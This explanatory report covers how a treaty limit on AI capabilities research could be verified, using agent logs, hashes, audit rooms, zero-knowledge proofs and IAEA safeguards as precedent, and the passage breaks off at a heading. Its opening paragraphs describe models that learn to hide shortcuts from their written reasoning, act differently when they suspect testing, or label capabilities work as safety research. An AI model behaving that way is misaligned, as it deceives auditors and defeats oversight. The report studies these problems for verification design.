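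Training can make a model's written reasoning less accurate. If a developer penalizes a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty also applies to what the model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. An auditor who relied on the model's admissions would then wrongly conclude that it was taking fewer shortcuts.

A model may also behave differently if it suspects that someone is testing it, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. Under a treaty, an agent would have good reason to expect an inspector to read any session.

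Reasoning is therefore more useful for finding violations than for ruling them out. If an agent writes that it will label a capabilities experiment "safety research" to save the allowance, the verifier has a strong reason to investigate. Reasoning that mentions only safety is weak evidence of compliance. Even an honest agent knows only what it has been told or has read in files, so a researcher who wanted to hide the project could give it a true but incomplete explanation, which the agent would then repeat in its reasoning.

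The parties could agree not to penalize written reasoning during training. A verifier could partly check compliance, because the code that rewards and penalizes a model is part of the training job, and the log can hold that code's fingerprint. A breach would not prove that the developer meant to hide anything, since it could have penalized the reasoning by mistake.

### Following the result

Links between log entries provide evidence that does not depend on anyone's account of their motives. Dean and Larsen's log connects an agent's session to the jobs it launched and records whether inference output feeds into training. To trace the 500 programming problems, an auditor could start from the March session in which the agent wrote them, take the fingerprint of the finished file, and search later training jobs for it. If job 5120 in June lists the same file among its datasets, the auditor knows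 that a safety test became training material.

The log has to allow for changes of use. In March, the correct answer to "does it feed into training?" was no. An append-only log should not let the company edit that answer in June, so the company would have to add a new entry that points back to the old one. Dean and Larsen also attach the training question to inference entries but not to R&D entries, so a dataset from an ordinary processing job would have no such marker, and the auditor would have to find it through the files that later jobs used.

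The parties would then have to decide whether to reclassify the March work. Writing the problems may have taken a few GPU-hours, while job 5120 might take 100,000 and would count as capabilities research anyway, so the verifier would lose little by leaving the March total unchanged. Westover and Sheffield similarly treat activities that need little computing as negligible. This simplifies the accounts but ignores the possibility that a few GPU-hours of agent work, such as the work on the faster training script, could be worth more than a large experiment.

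Matching fingerprints finds only exact copies. If the second team reworded the problems, the new file would have a different hash. Dean and Larsen count customer output as "trained on" even if the company paraphrases it first, but a verifier could detect the paraphrasing only if the log also recorded which file the new one came from, or if an inspector compared the texts. Reused ideas are even harder to trace. A researcher who learned from job 4417 which kinds of web pages make a model better at coding could use that knowledge in June without opening any of the old files.

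One company's logs may also not be enough to show the purpose of an agent's work. Lifland points out that auditors would have to check that a company was not getting AI research from models deployed outside it, or using another company's models for its own research. In the second case, the agent's instructions would be in one company's log and the experiment it launched in another's. An auditor would need access to both logs and an identifier that appears in each to connect the task to the job.

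## Protecting trade secrets and military information

The records that best show the purpose of an agent's work are also the ones a prover least wants a rival to read. The transcript of session 4409 contains a research idea, and the results of job 4417 show whether it worked, which could save a competitor 96,000 GPU-hours. Results from a failed experiment are valuable too, because a rival can avoid repeating it. The resulting weights are the product itself. The same log holds customers' prompts, perhaps including those of a defense ministry that rents the model.

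A log could still reveal secrets with its text blacked out. Suppose China saw only how many hashes an American site sent each hour. If customer traffic fell by a third in April, the prover might have moved chips to a large training run, and a recovery in June might mean that a new model was nearly ready. If the log also listed accounts, a burst of traffic from a military account could reveal an operation. Encrypting the contents helps only partly. The recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues leaves each tool's name and time of use readable, so a reader could count the training jobs that agents submitted each night.

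The prover could blur the pattern by sending filler traffic whenever demand is low. But the verifier also uses traffic volume to look for missing work, so the prover would have to declare the filler and reproduce it in audits. It would be simpler to report less often and less precisely. For the 10% rule, the verifier doesn't need to know how capabilities research changed from day to day, only whether it stayed under 3.36 million GPU-hours.

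### Guessing what a hash hides

Nobody can run a good hash function backward, but anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. Cankaya and colleagues work out how long a message must be to withstand this. They start with a chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second, the speed of a Bitcoin-mining chip. In a month it can try

200 trillion × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 5.2 × 10^20 guesses.

With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are 200,000^n possible messages of n tokens. The chip can try them all within a month if n is no more than

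log(5.2 × 10^20) / log(200,000) ≈ 3.9.

A thousand chips would raise this length only to 4.5 tokens, because each extra token multiplies the work by 200,000. But real text is more predictable. If only 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow each previous one, a single chip could guess messages of about seven tokens. The advice is therefore to send at least ten tokens, since a ten-token message would have 10^30 possibilities, which would take the chip about 160 million years to try.

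The chip speed is pessimistic, since hashing longer messages would probably be 10 to 100 times slower. The figure of 1,000 plausible tokens looks too optimistic, because a verifier with a good language model could try the most likely continuations first, and routine code may have only ten or so at each step. The chip could then guess about 20 tokens in a month, and ten tokens almost instantly. Hashing about 100 packets together, the other suggestion, is much safer. Even with ten options per token and one token per packet, that leaves 10^100 possibilities.

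For a job list, the random number in the commitment keeps the verifier from guessing the contents. Network traffic is harder to protect, because a prover that chose the random numbers could hide messages in them, and the verifier would know any numbers that the two sides generated together. Replies today often contain unpredictable metadata that would prevent guessing, but Cankaya and colleagues think future formats might leave it out.

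Log entries need the same protection. To prove that job 4417 is in the toy Merkle tree, the prover gives the verifier 25, the hash of the neighboring entry, job 4416. If that entry said only "inference, 8 GPUs, 2 hours", the verifier could soon guess it and check the guess against the hash. Each entry therefore needs its own random number, which the prover keeps secret until it reveals the entry.

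### Opening one record at a time

*Selective disclosure* lets the prover reveal one record and keep the rest secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues do this with a hierarchy of keys. The software derives a key for each batch of events from a master key, then a key for each event from its batch key. Nobody can work back from an event's key to the batch key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys, decrypts those events and checks that their contents match the hashes in the log.

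The scheme assumes a cooperative audit. A court or a spy that obtained a batch key could read every event in that batch, which held a hundred events in the prototype's tests. The log also contains a hash of each event's readable contents, so someone with the log could guess a short, predictable event and confirm the guess against the hash, unless the event includes random data.

Selective disclosure poses a more basic problem between rival states, because whoever receives a key can read the whole record. A verifier that drew 3,200 records every two weeks would soon have a good random sample of the prover's research. The method suits a domestic auditor bound to confidentiality, but a rival state needs a way to test an opened record without reading it.

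### The audit room

Cankaya would build a guarded room for this inside the prover's own data center, so that confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. (A rival could store an encrypted copy until someone broke the cipher.) The room might need only three racks of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They would come from different suppliers and share as little code as possible, so that a single flaw would be unlikely to affect all three. An audit would go as follows:

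1. The verifier sends in the hashes it wants to check over a one-way link. The receiving end has no laser, so it cannot send anything back.
2. The prover supplies the data behind those hashes, and all three sets of computers receive identical copies.
3. Each set checks the hashes, re-runs the workload and tests whether it complied with the rule.
4. The computers compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless the verdicts agree.
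5. Both sides receive the same minimal answer. If all is well, it contains only the hashes that the verifier asked about. If not, it can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

The verifier's computers do see the prover's secrets, but they can communicate only through an answer whose form both sides have fixed in advance.

The verifier's machines could still leak a little information by failing on purpose. If the verifier's rack gives a wrong verdict, no answer comes out, and people outside learn that a fault occurred. Cankaya counts each fault as one leaked bit and wants the parties to agree on how many faults to tolerate. At one fault a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take 22 billion years, but a single bit could reveal whether the prover's next model has dropped a standard design.

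The answers can leak more information than the faults do. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions about the same record can single out one possibility in a million. Cankaya proposes that the trusted equipment check that both sides have signed a program before running it, so the prover can refuse a question designed to extract secrets. But a prover who has read every test can prepare for it. Harack and colleagues' scheme lets the verifier bring secret tests. An agreement could allow some secret tests if it strictly limited the number of answers about any one record.

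Researchers also disagree about where to put the room. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that the parties build, maintain and secure together. This leaves fewer places to guard, but the prover's secrets have to travel there, and a single break-in could expose both sides' secrets. Cankaya prefers a room at each site but concedes that every additional room adds another place where information could leak. A room at each site seems manageable for a few very large data centers, but a shared facility is more realistic for hundreds of smaller ones.

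### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. A 1969 US report, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, found that demonstrating the destruction of weapons would reveal "many items of classified weapon design information" even with the least intrusive inspection. Inspectors need to measure an object's radiation to confirm that it is a warhead, but a warhead's radiation also reveals details of its design.

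Engineers responded with information barriers, the pass-or-fail devices described earlier. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and Finney, 2012) reproduces a design with a simple display, a one-way data path and a "security watchdog" that reacts to events such as someone opening the enclosure. Cankaya describes two such systems. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect, and TRIS used custom hardware for one specific logical operation.

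According to *Hardware Security at the Limit*, decades of research on warhead inspection produced several prototypes but no viable and widely accepted system. The traditional designs relied on complex electronics, so the warhead's owner worried that the device might secretly store or transmit the measurement, while the inspector worried that it would show "pass" for a fake. Letting the inspector take the device home would ease the inspector's worry but make the owner's worse.

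An audit room has to do far more than a barrier such as TRIS, which analyzed a compressed radiation spectrum. The audit room must re-run large models and accept new screening software. But data are easier to check than warheads in two respects. First, each side can give its own computers an exact copy of the same file and expect exactly the same answer, whereas two radiation measurements always differ slightly. Second, inspectors checking a warhead against a template need a reference warhead that they know to be genuine, while the fingerprint of an approved model is an exact reference that takes up almost no storage. The audit room loses this second advantage when it has to judge the purpose of a computation, because there is no such fingerprint for "capabilities research".

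In 2014 papers collected by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, Princeton researchers looked for a way to verify warheads without measuring their secret design. Suppose a genuine warhead adds 30, 70 and 50 counts to three detectors. The owner secretly preloads the detectors with 70, 30 and 50 counts, so a genuine warhead brings all three to 100. The inspector sees three equal readings and learns nothing about the design, while a fake would produce uneven readings. The inspector also randomly assigns the preloaded sets of detectors to the warheads, so the owner cannot prepare a set to suit a fake.

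### Zero-knowledge proofs

This is a physical version of a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. For an AI model, the prover claims to know hidden data w, which contains the weights, such that C(x, w) = y. Here C is a public computation (such as running a certain type of model), x is the input and y is the output. The prover's software turns the computation into a vast set of equations and commits to the intermediate values. Random challenges then test combinations of the equations, and one false step would make almost all of those combinations fail. Random masking keeps the answers from revealing the weights.

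Such proofs could replace the re-runs in the audit room, so the verifier's computers would never handle the prover's secrets. Cankaya treats them as a second plan for when they mature, and they have improved quickly. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced the FlashProve system in November and suggested that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented another system the same month and compared it with FlashProve. The table also includes zkLLM, an earlier system that Cankaya used to estimate costs.

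| System | Largest model tested | Proving speed | Longest text | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens on one GPU | 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU | 16,384 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens a second on one GPU | 1,024 tokens | Yes |

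At the text lengths tested, a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Proving everything would therefore take dozens of times as much computing as the work being checked, but proving a random sample takes very little. At FlashProve's speed, one GPU would take about eight hours to prove 3,200 passages of 1,024 tokens each.

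The proofs' limited coverage is the harder problem. Research agents often resend conversations of many thousands of tokens, far longer than FlashProve's 1,024-token passages. FlashProve normally checks only the last token of each passage and never checks random token choices. Sable checks whole replies, including the random choices, but Solberg warns that Sable would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, or roughly six audits of 3,200 proofs each.

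Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. In tests, Sable's version of one model ranked the same next token first as the original at only 86.3% of positions, and FlashProve's version differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. If the example facility served the original model, its network taps would have recorded replies that the proof could not reproduce. The prover could instead serve the whole-number version to everyone. Switching to whole numbers lowered the scores of two of Solberg's models by less than two percentage points on a pair of standard tests. According to Cankaya, proving the original arithmetic, including its rounding, is still an open problem. So is hiding a language model's architecture, which standard systems have to publish and which may be a trade secret.

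The technology is further behind for training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning, on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, takes about a thousand times as long as running the step. Proving time may grow slowly with model size, however. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a model 104 times as large took only 8.3 times as long to prove, or 131 seconds for a 512-token sample at 13 billion parameters. Proving a training run on 1,000 GPUs, such as job 4417, is still far beyond these results.

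Giving up some secrecy allows faster proofs. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) generated proofs in milliseconds for a model on which zkLLM took over six minutes. But each proof reveals some of the model's weights and internal values, so the method suits open models better than secret ones.

In principle, the prover could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an AI inspector had read the hidden transcript of session 4409 and judged the session's purpose to be permitted. But the inspector would have to be a fixed program that the prover could run privately, so the prover could reword its instructions to agents until they passed. An audit room with some secret tests is therefore better for judging purpose, while zero-knowledge proofs are more promising for showing which model ran.

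### Should military sites be exempt?

If an agreement exempts military data centers, a state can move its restricted research there. An exempt site the size of the example facility would supply 33.6 million GPU-hours every two weeks, ten times the allowance, and the civilian logs would show no violation. But defense ministries may stop their governments from signing an agreement that includes military sites, because inspectors might learn which targets a military studies, how much it relies on AI, or simply where its computers are.

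Exempting sites would not protect all the secrets, because armed forces also rent commercial models. Exempting military customers as well would be worse for the verifier, because any research agent could then run under a military account.

The one strong argument for a total exemption is that a limit on civilian research may be better than no agreement. That holds only if military computing is small or hard to convert to research. A capped exemption is easier to defend. If each side may keep 2,000 uninspected GPUs, those GPUs supply 672,000 GPU-hours in two weeks. The parties could count all of those hours as capabilities research and subtract them from the side's allowance. The state would keep its military secrets but give up a fifth of its permitted research. The parties would still need to know that the exempt site has no more than 2,000 GPUs.

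Harack and colleagues design for the harder case, in which a treaty covers even the most sensitive uses. Their neutral data center could test military workloads without revealing them to either side. They also suggest delaying the checks until the information is less sensitive. The plan for a military operation may be safe to reveal after six months, but a breach of the research limit would also go unnoticed for that long.

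Another idea listed for further study is a data center built into containers. Inspectors would verify the equipment, and the military would then move it to an undisclosed location. This protects the location as well as the work, but monitoring has to continue without revealing where the containers are, and inspectors cannot easily return to check for tampering.

The easiest step, which needs no treaty, is for states to stop building AI data centers next to advanced military hardware. Inspectors could then check the chips without also seeing the weapons. This does not hide military work done on the chips themselves, but it removes one reason to keep inspectors out.

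Harack and colleagues expect verification of detailed rules for weapons that carry their own AI to remain limited even after five years of serious effort. A research limit can exempt these weapons with little loss of effectiveness, because a drone's processor is poorly suited to running large experiments. Since the exemption would depend on the hardware, a military data center would follow the same rule as a civilian one.

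## Custody of equipment and records, and the nuclear safeguards model

In both civilian and military data centers, the verifier's meters and taps would be in a building the prover runs, usually with no inspector in the room. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has worked under these conditions for decades. It has about 275 inspectors for more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, so it relies heavily on unattended instruments.

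### Instruments in somebody else's plant

The agency's checks, called *safeguards*, start with inspectors comparing the operator's records with the fuel and canisters they can count, weigh or measure themselves. Between visits, cameras and seals maintain *continuity of knowledge*, which means that the agency can still vouch for an earlier finding because any change would have left evidence. Suppose inspectors count 60 spent fuel assemblies in a storage pond in March. If the seals are intact in June and the camera recorded no crane at work, the March count still holds. If the camera failed for a week in May, the inspectors may have to count again.

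The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes cameras that take still pictures often enough to capture the removal of an object at least twice, which also shows which way it went. The camera unit signs and encrypts each picture inside a sealed housing, so a picture swapped on its way to the agency's headquarters in Vienna would fail the signature check.

An electronic seal can show that someone opened a door or lid, but it can't prevent them from doing so. It closes a loop of optical fiber around the door or lid and sends a pulse of light through the fiber about eight times a second. If someone opens the loop, the seal records when and for how long. If someone opens the seal's housing, the seal erases its cryptographic keys. An emergency battery that lasts about ten years ensures that it has the power to erase them.

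Where material is hard to reach, the agency often puts two devices, such as a seal and a camera, on the same route by which it could be removed, and picks pairs that no single fault or trick would defeat. The same precaution would help a verifier at the example facility. Suppose each of two power meters is out of order 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. The whole site could use up its two-week capabilities allowance in about 34 hours, so with only one meter, a prover that timed its cheating to the outages could use two extra allowances a year. If the two meters' faults are independent, both will be out together for only about 53 minutes a year. If both run on the same power supply, most of that advantage disappears.

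Instruments also report their own condition, including battery charge, equipment failures and signs of tampering. The agency collects these data every night from the systems it monitors remotely, so technicians can often fix a problem before it leaves a gap in the record. Remote monitoring began in 1997 and had reached 137 facilities by about 2020, according to an IAEA brochure reproduced by the American Nuclear Society. But the state has to agree before an unattended system sends its data out of the plant, according to the IAEA's 2022 glossary.

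Sometimes the agency shares equipment with the operator. In one plutonium plant, the operator owns a network of 142 neutron detectors, and the agency adds its own authentication so that it can rely on the readings. Designers can also plan for monitoring before construction. Whitlock, writing in the *Brazilian Journal of Radiation Sciences*, describes a Canadian reactor design that refuels while running. Inspectors cannot reach the fuel until it arrives in the storage bay, so the standard design includes monitors that track it on the way.

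The agency generally does not give states detailed readings from its instruments. Secrecy aside, an operator who knew that a scale read slightly low could adjust its declarations to match and remove a little material at a time. In the earlier example of the power meter that reads 1% low, a prover that learned of the error could keep 1,400 supposedly idle GPUs busy without causing a discrepancy. The agency does share some data, and since 2009 an automated system has released readings only after the operator or state submits its own declaration. A prover could likewise be required to commit to its log before seeing the meter readings.

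### Iran after 2021

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers let the agency monitor more than ordinary safeguards cover, including the workshops that made centrifuge parts and the production of uranium ore concentrate and heavy water. The United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the extra measures but agreed temporarily to keep the cameras running and store the recordings. It would hand them over if the United States lifted sanctions and erase them otherwise. The arrangement lapsed that June, and the agency still had no access to the recordings. Inspectors later serviced the cameras and replaced the storage media, but the recordings stayed in Iran under both sides' seals. In June 2022, after the agency's board passed a resolution criticizing Iran, Iran ordered the removal of 27 cameras.

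The agency later reported that it had lost, and could not restore, continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, key centrifuge parts, heavy water and ore concentrate. Even if Iran had handed over every recording, none would have covered the time after the cameras were removed.

Inspectors kept visiting Iran's declared enrichment plants until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed the plants. The next month, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) by law. Iran's stated reasons were security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). In 2026 the agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*).

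The agency's latest report, from November 2026, is confidential, but the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) describes its contents. Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites. They also cannot verify what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which they should normally check every month. That stockpile contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency treats 25 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so the unverified material could supply about ten bombs. The agency also does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran declared that plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began.

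The weak point was access, not the cameras and seals. The agency could have used a signature to detect edits to a recording, but only once Iran let it see the recording. Signed records protect evidence about the past, but they don't give anyone the power to enter a building or collect a memory card. The damage was limited in part because the agency knew when each kind of monitoring stopped, so it could say which of its findings had lapsed and which still held.

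Iran may be a harsher test than the United States and China would face. It was under sanctions and then under attack, and it had no inspectors of its own in American plants. If two rivals monitored each other, a party that withheld its records could expect to lose access to the other's. Both would therefore have a reason to keep cooperating as long as they valued what they learned, but one refusal could quickly end monitoring on both sides.

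### How a data center differs from a nuclear plant

If Iran lets inspectors back in, they can look for the uranium and weigh it. A verifier that had lost access to the example facility for a year could similarly return and count 100,000 GPUs. But the example rule limits the work done on the GPUs, and the verifier could no longer observe that year's work. Old logs and saved models might reveal some of it, unless the prover had deleted them. Seals are also less useful on disks than on fuel casks. An intact seal on a cask is good evidence that the fuel is still inside, but the weights on a sealed disk could have been copied before the inspector attached the seal.

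Inspectors also have less time to react in a data center. Moving a fuel assembly takes heavy equipment and is slow enough for occasional photographs to capture. Software can reassign 10,000 GPUs without anyone touching them, and an operator could use a full extra allowance undetected during 34 hours without monitoring. The agency's detection-time goals, which set how quickly inspectors should notice a diversion, therefore do not apply directly to data centers.

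The amount of data differs even more. One of the agency's older camera units could store 150,000 pictures, enough for one a minute for over three months. At the earlier estimate of up to 200,000 agent actions a second, the example facility could produce that many records in under a second. The agency can use software to pick out pictures that show movement and have inspectors judge them. An AI verifier would have to leave nearly all the reading to software, so an error in that software would matter more. When a seal or camera suggests a problem, the agency can usually resolve it by measuring the nuclear material. An AI verifier can re-run a suspicious job, but only if the job was logged and the prover kept the inputs.

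The largest institutional gap is that no agency inspects data centers. The IAEA has safeguards agreements with 183 states, according to the brochure, and has its own staff, laboratories and procedures for approving equipment. Independent experts look for weaknesses in its seals and unattended systems. Host states may still suspect that information will leak, but the equipment at least belongs to an international body they have joined.

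Even an established agency could not use its methods unchanged in a data center. The IAEA's cameras send encrypted data out of the plant, and the state has a right to know what kind of information they send but cannot read every message. A prover would be unlikely to accept this arrangement for a device attached to a cable carrying its model weights, so Cankaya and colleagues' gateway lets the prover check every hash that leaves. Power meters pose a smaller risk because they never touch the data, but the prover would still want to confirm that they contain no hidden radio.

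### When more monitoring makes agreement harder

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) suggests that companies and cloud providers keep tamper-evident records and send selected ones to a technical secretariat governed jointly by the United States and China. The secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and other monitoring, and request access if it found discrepancies. Daley's example is an agreement to declare large training runs in advance, which is easier to check than a limit on agents' research.

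Such a body would not settle how much doubt each government should accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were at issue because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but seismologists did not set either number. Daley argues that each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to tolerate. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

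Daley's main warning is that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Suppose the verifier wants to reduce the 700,000 unexplained GPU-hours in the earlier balance and asks for a power meter on every rack. The readings might also reveal when the prover starts a large training run, so the prover agrees only if it can delay them by weeks. Opponents of the deal in the verifier's capital then cite the delay and demand more inspections. Better AI analysis would not solve this problem, because it would help the verifier find secrets as well as violations in the same readings.

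According to the Associated Press, Iran objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program and asked the International Atomic Energy Agency to keep what it knew confidential. A state that expects an attack may fear that an accurate list of its facilities will be used to choose targets. Records showing which data center building runs the most valuable work would similarly help an attacker, even though large data centers are hard to hide.

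The cycle can be broken, since the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles included on-site inspections despite the deadlock of 1963. But Daley also points out that some arms control agreements rest partly on an acceptance of parity. A side that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance has less reason to accept monitoring.

### Who makes the devices and holds the keys

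Custody at the example facility could be divided roughly as follows:

| Item | Who supplies or creates it | Where it stays | What the verifier keeps if the prover withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meters | Verifier | On site, under both sides' seals | Readings that have left the site |
| Network taps | Both, each trusting its own processors | On the links into each pod | Hashes it has received |
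| Signing keys | Each device creates its own | Inside the device | Public keys for checking old signatures |
| Checkpoints | Prover, with witnesses' countersignatures | With both governments and the witnesses | Every checkpoint received |
| Transcripts, code and weights | Prover | On the prover's site | Only their hashes |

If the prover made the meters, the verifier would have to trust the party it was checking. The verifier could instead make 20 identical meters and let the prover choose ten at random to take apart and check for hidden transmitters. Those ten could not go back into service, but meters are cheap compared with GPUs. Complex chips are much harder to check this way, so equipment that handles readable data needs the stricter arrangement used in the gateway.

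Seals have the same problem on a smaller scale. If only the verifier's seal protected a cabinet, the verifier could open it, change something and attach a new seal. If each side attached its own seal, neither could open the cabinet alone without leaving evidence. The two seals should use different methods, so that a party that learned to defeat one would still have to defeat the other.

If either side held the meter's signing key, it could invent readings. The verifier could use them to accuse the prover, or the prover could use them to clear itself. So the meter, like the attested logger, should generate its own key after installation and never release it, while both sides record the matching public key. Like the IAEA's electronic seals, the meter should erase the key if someone opens it. Both sides would then have to replace the meter together and log the date. Otherwise, a prover could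 break a meter on purpose, claim it was an accident, and install another whose key it chose.

Keys that unlock stored data need different rules. The prover could encrypt an archive of transcripts with a key that takes two shares to reconstruct, one from each side. The verifier could be sure that the prover had not opened the archive to rewrite it, though the prover might have kept another copy of the contents. The prover could still keep the verifier from reading the archive by refusing to supply its share, much as Iran kept recordings under joint seals without letting the agency watch them.

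If a neutral institution held a third key share and any two shares could open the archive, the verifier and the institution could in principle read the prover's transcripts without its consent. Few states would accept that, and a state that did could still block access by cutting the power or removing the disks. Shared keys are therefore much better at preventing misuse of an archive by one party than at guaranteeing access to it.

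### Where readable records stay, and for how long

Hashes can leave the site with the precautions against guessing described earlier. Cankaya's plan for an audit room would keep the plaintext, the readable form of the records, on the prover's site. A second copy in a neutral country would still be available if a fire destroyed the first or the prover refused access to it, but it would also give thieves another target.

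The agreement also has to set how long the prover keeps its records. The minimum is the time the verifier needs to choose its samples, finish the audit and resolve any dispute. Tracing how the prover used its research requires keeping them longer. If the prover deleted its March transcripts in May and turned the 500 cyberattack problems from March into training data in June, an auditor would miss the connection. Keeping everything for years would catch more such cases, but it would also give a spy years of research to steal and would conflict with promises to delete customers' data.

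At full load, the example facility would produce about 480 terabytes of output text alone every two weeks, at two bytes a token. The parties could decide what to keep based on age and importance. The prover might, for example, keep all readable records for six months, records of the largest jobs for three years, and anything under investigation until the case closes. The verifier would have to name the records it wanted before their retention period ended, without learning their contents. Hashes take up far less room, so both sides could keep them indefinitely.

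Each deletion should leave a record that lists the hashes of the deleted files and the rule that allowed it. Early deletion should count as a violation, like any other missing original, unless the prover can show that it was an accident. A prover should have no right to make retention depend on a later concession, as Iran did when it threatened to erase its recordings if sanctions continued.

### If a party withdraws

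A notice period protects against a sudden exit only if the limit and the monitoring continue until the period ends, and the prover might refuse to honor that too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, requires three months' notice of withdrawal. If the example facility stopped allowing monitoring on the day it gave notice, it would have about 216 million unmonitored GPU-hours over those three months, or 64 two-week allowances.

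The verifier's best protection is to collect as much data as possible before the prover stops cooperating. If the prover denied it access to the meter, the verifier would lose any readings still stored there. Sending the readings out every hour would prevent this but reveal the daily pattern of work, which the prover wants to hide. Sending only a commitment to the readings each hour would hide the pattern, but the prover could later refuse to open the commitments, leaving the verifier with hashes instead of readings.

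One compromise is *escrow*, in which a neutral institution holds the readings. The meter would send the institution encrypted readings every hour, and the institution would give the verifier a two-week total. If the prover blocked inspections or the meter stopped reporting for longer than an agreed time, the institution would release the hourly readings up to that point. The prover would have to trust the institution not to release them early. That is easier to accept for power readings than for transcripts, because leaked power readings would reveal when the site was busy but not how its models work.

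After a withdrawal, the prover would probably keep its plaintext and the verifier its hashes, meter readings and reports. The verifier might also ask for its devices back, because the prover could study any left behind for ways to defeat other devices of the same model, even after they had erased their keys. The agreement should therefore let inspectors retrieve or destroy the devices during the notice period.

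If the two sides later resumed cooperation, the verifier could ask for transcripts from before the break and use the old hashes to confirm that the prover had not changed them. It would have no hashes for the time after the break, and the parties would have to start again with a new count of the chips.

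## Audit after the fact and verification in real time

Even while both parties cooperate, a verifier learns of a violation some time after it begins. This delay is the *detection time*. For a limit on AI research, it is the sum of four shorter delays:

1. **Recording** lasts until evidence of the work reaches the verifier, if only as a hash.
2. **Selection** lasts until the verifier picks a record that would reveal the violation.
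3. **Analysis** lasts until the verifier has re-run the job, read the transcripts or compared the log with the meters.
4. **Adjudication** lasts until the parties, or a body they have appointed, decide whether the prover broke the rule.

Suppose the prover reports every 14 days, the interval Dean and Larsen use as an example. The audit takes 7 days, and the parties then have 30 days to settle any dispute. A violation that starts on the first day of a reporting period can run for 14 + 7 + 30 = 51 days. On 6,000 GPUs, the number that an error of 6% could hide at the example facility, it would use

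6,000 GPUs × 51 days × 24 hours ≈ 7.3 million GPU-hours,

or more than two full allowances. This assumes that the first audit picks a revealing record.

The dispute takes up most of the 51 days. An agreement could require the prover to suspend the disputed work as soon as the audit flags it, which would end the violation after 21 days and about 3 million GPU-hours. That rule would also let a verifier halt a rival's research with a false accusation, so a prover that is later cleared should get the lost hours back. Daley discusses a weaker bargain in which each side only wants warning of what the other is doing. An unresolved discrepancy on day 21 may be enough for that, without a verdict.

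### Checking every day

More frequent sampling shortens the selection stage. If 0.1% of the prover's records are false and the verifier checks 100 a day, it has a 9.5% chance of finding a false one each day, so the expected wait is 1 / 0.095, or about 10.5 days. If the verifier made the same number of checks in batches of 1,400 every two weeks, each batch would have a 75% chance of finding a false record, and the expected wait would be 18.6 days.

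These waits are averages, and with daily checks the verifier has a 5% chance of finding nothing in the first 30 days. A hundred checks a day would take a modest amount of computation. Cankaya estimates that a single GPU can produce about 108 zero-knowledge proofs a day for a model with 13 billion parameters, and that ten GPUs could do the same for a model 100 times as large.

The hidden work on 6,000 GPUs would be much easier to catch in a sample than 0.1% of records. If the prover had logged it under false labels and the verifier sampled by GPU-hour, 100 checks would almost certainly include some of it on the first day. The delay would then come from working out that the labels were false. Sampling would still miss any work the prover had not logged.

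### Deadlines for nuclear material

The IAEA's 2001 glossary defines detection time as the longest period that may pass between a diversion of nuclear material and its discovery. According to the glossary, this period should roughly match the *conversion time*, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon.

| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
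| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The IAEA's detection goals only loosely match the conversion times. A state that diverted plutonium metal could finish the weapon parts in about a week, well before the one-month detection goal. The agency also allowed itself longer in states where it had concluded that there were no undeclared nuclear materials or activities. Its 2022 glossary keeps the conversion times but describes detection time as an estimate for planning inspections, which the agency now tailors to each state.

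*The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) reported that specialists disagreed widely about whether to put effort into faster or more sensitive detection. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, notes that the IAEA gives more weight to whether a significant quantity is missing over the whole accounting period, usually a year. That priority suits uranium better than AI research, because inspectors cannot measure computing after it has happened.

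### The matching period for research agents

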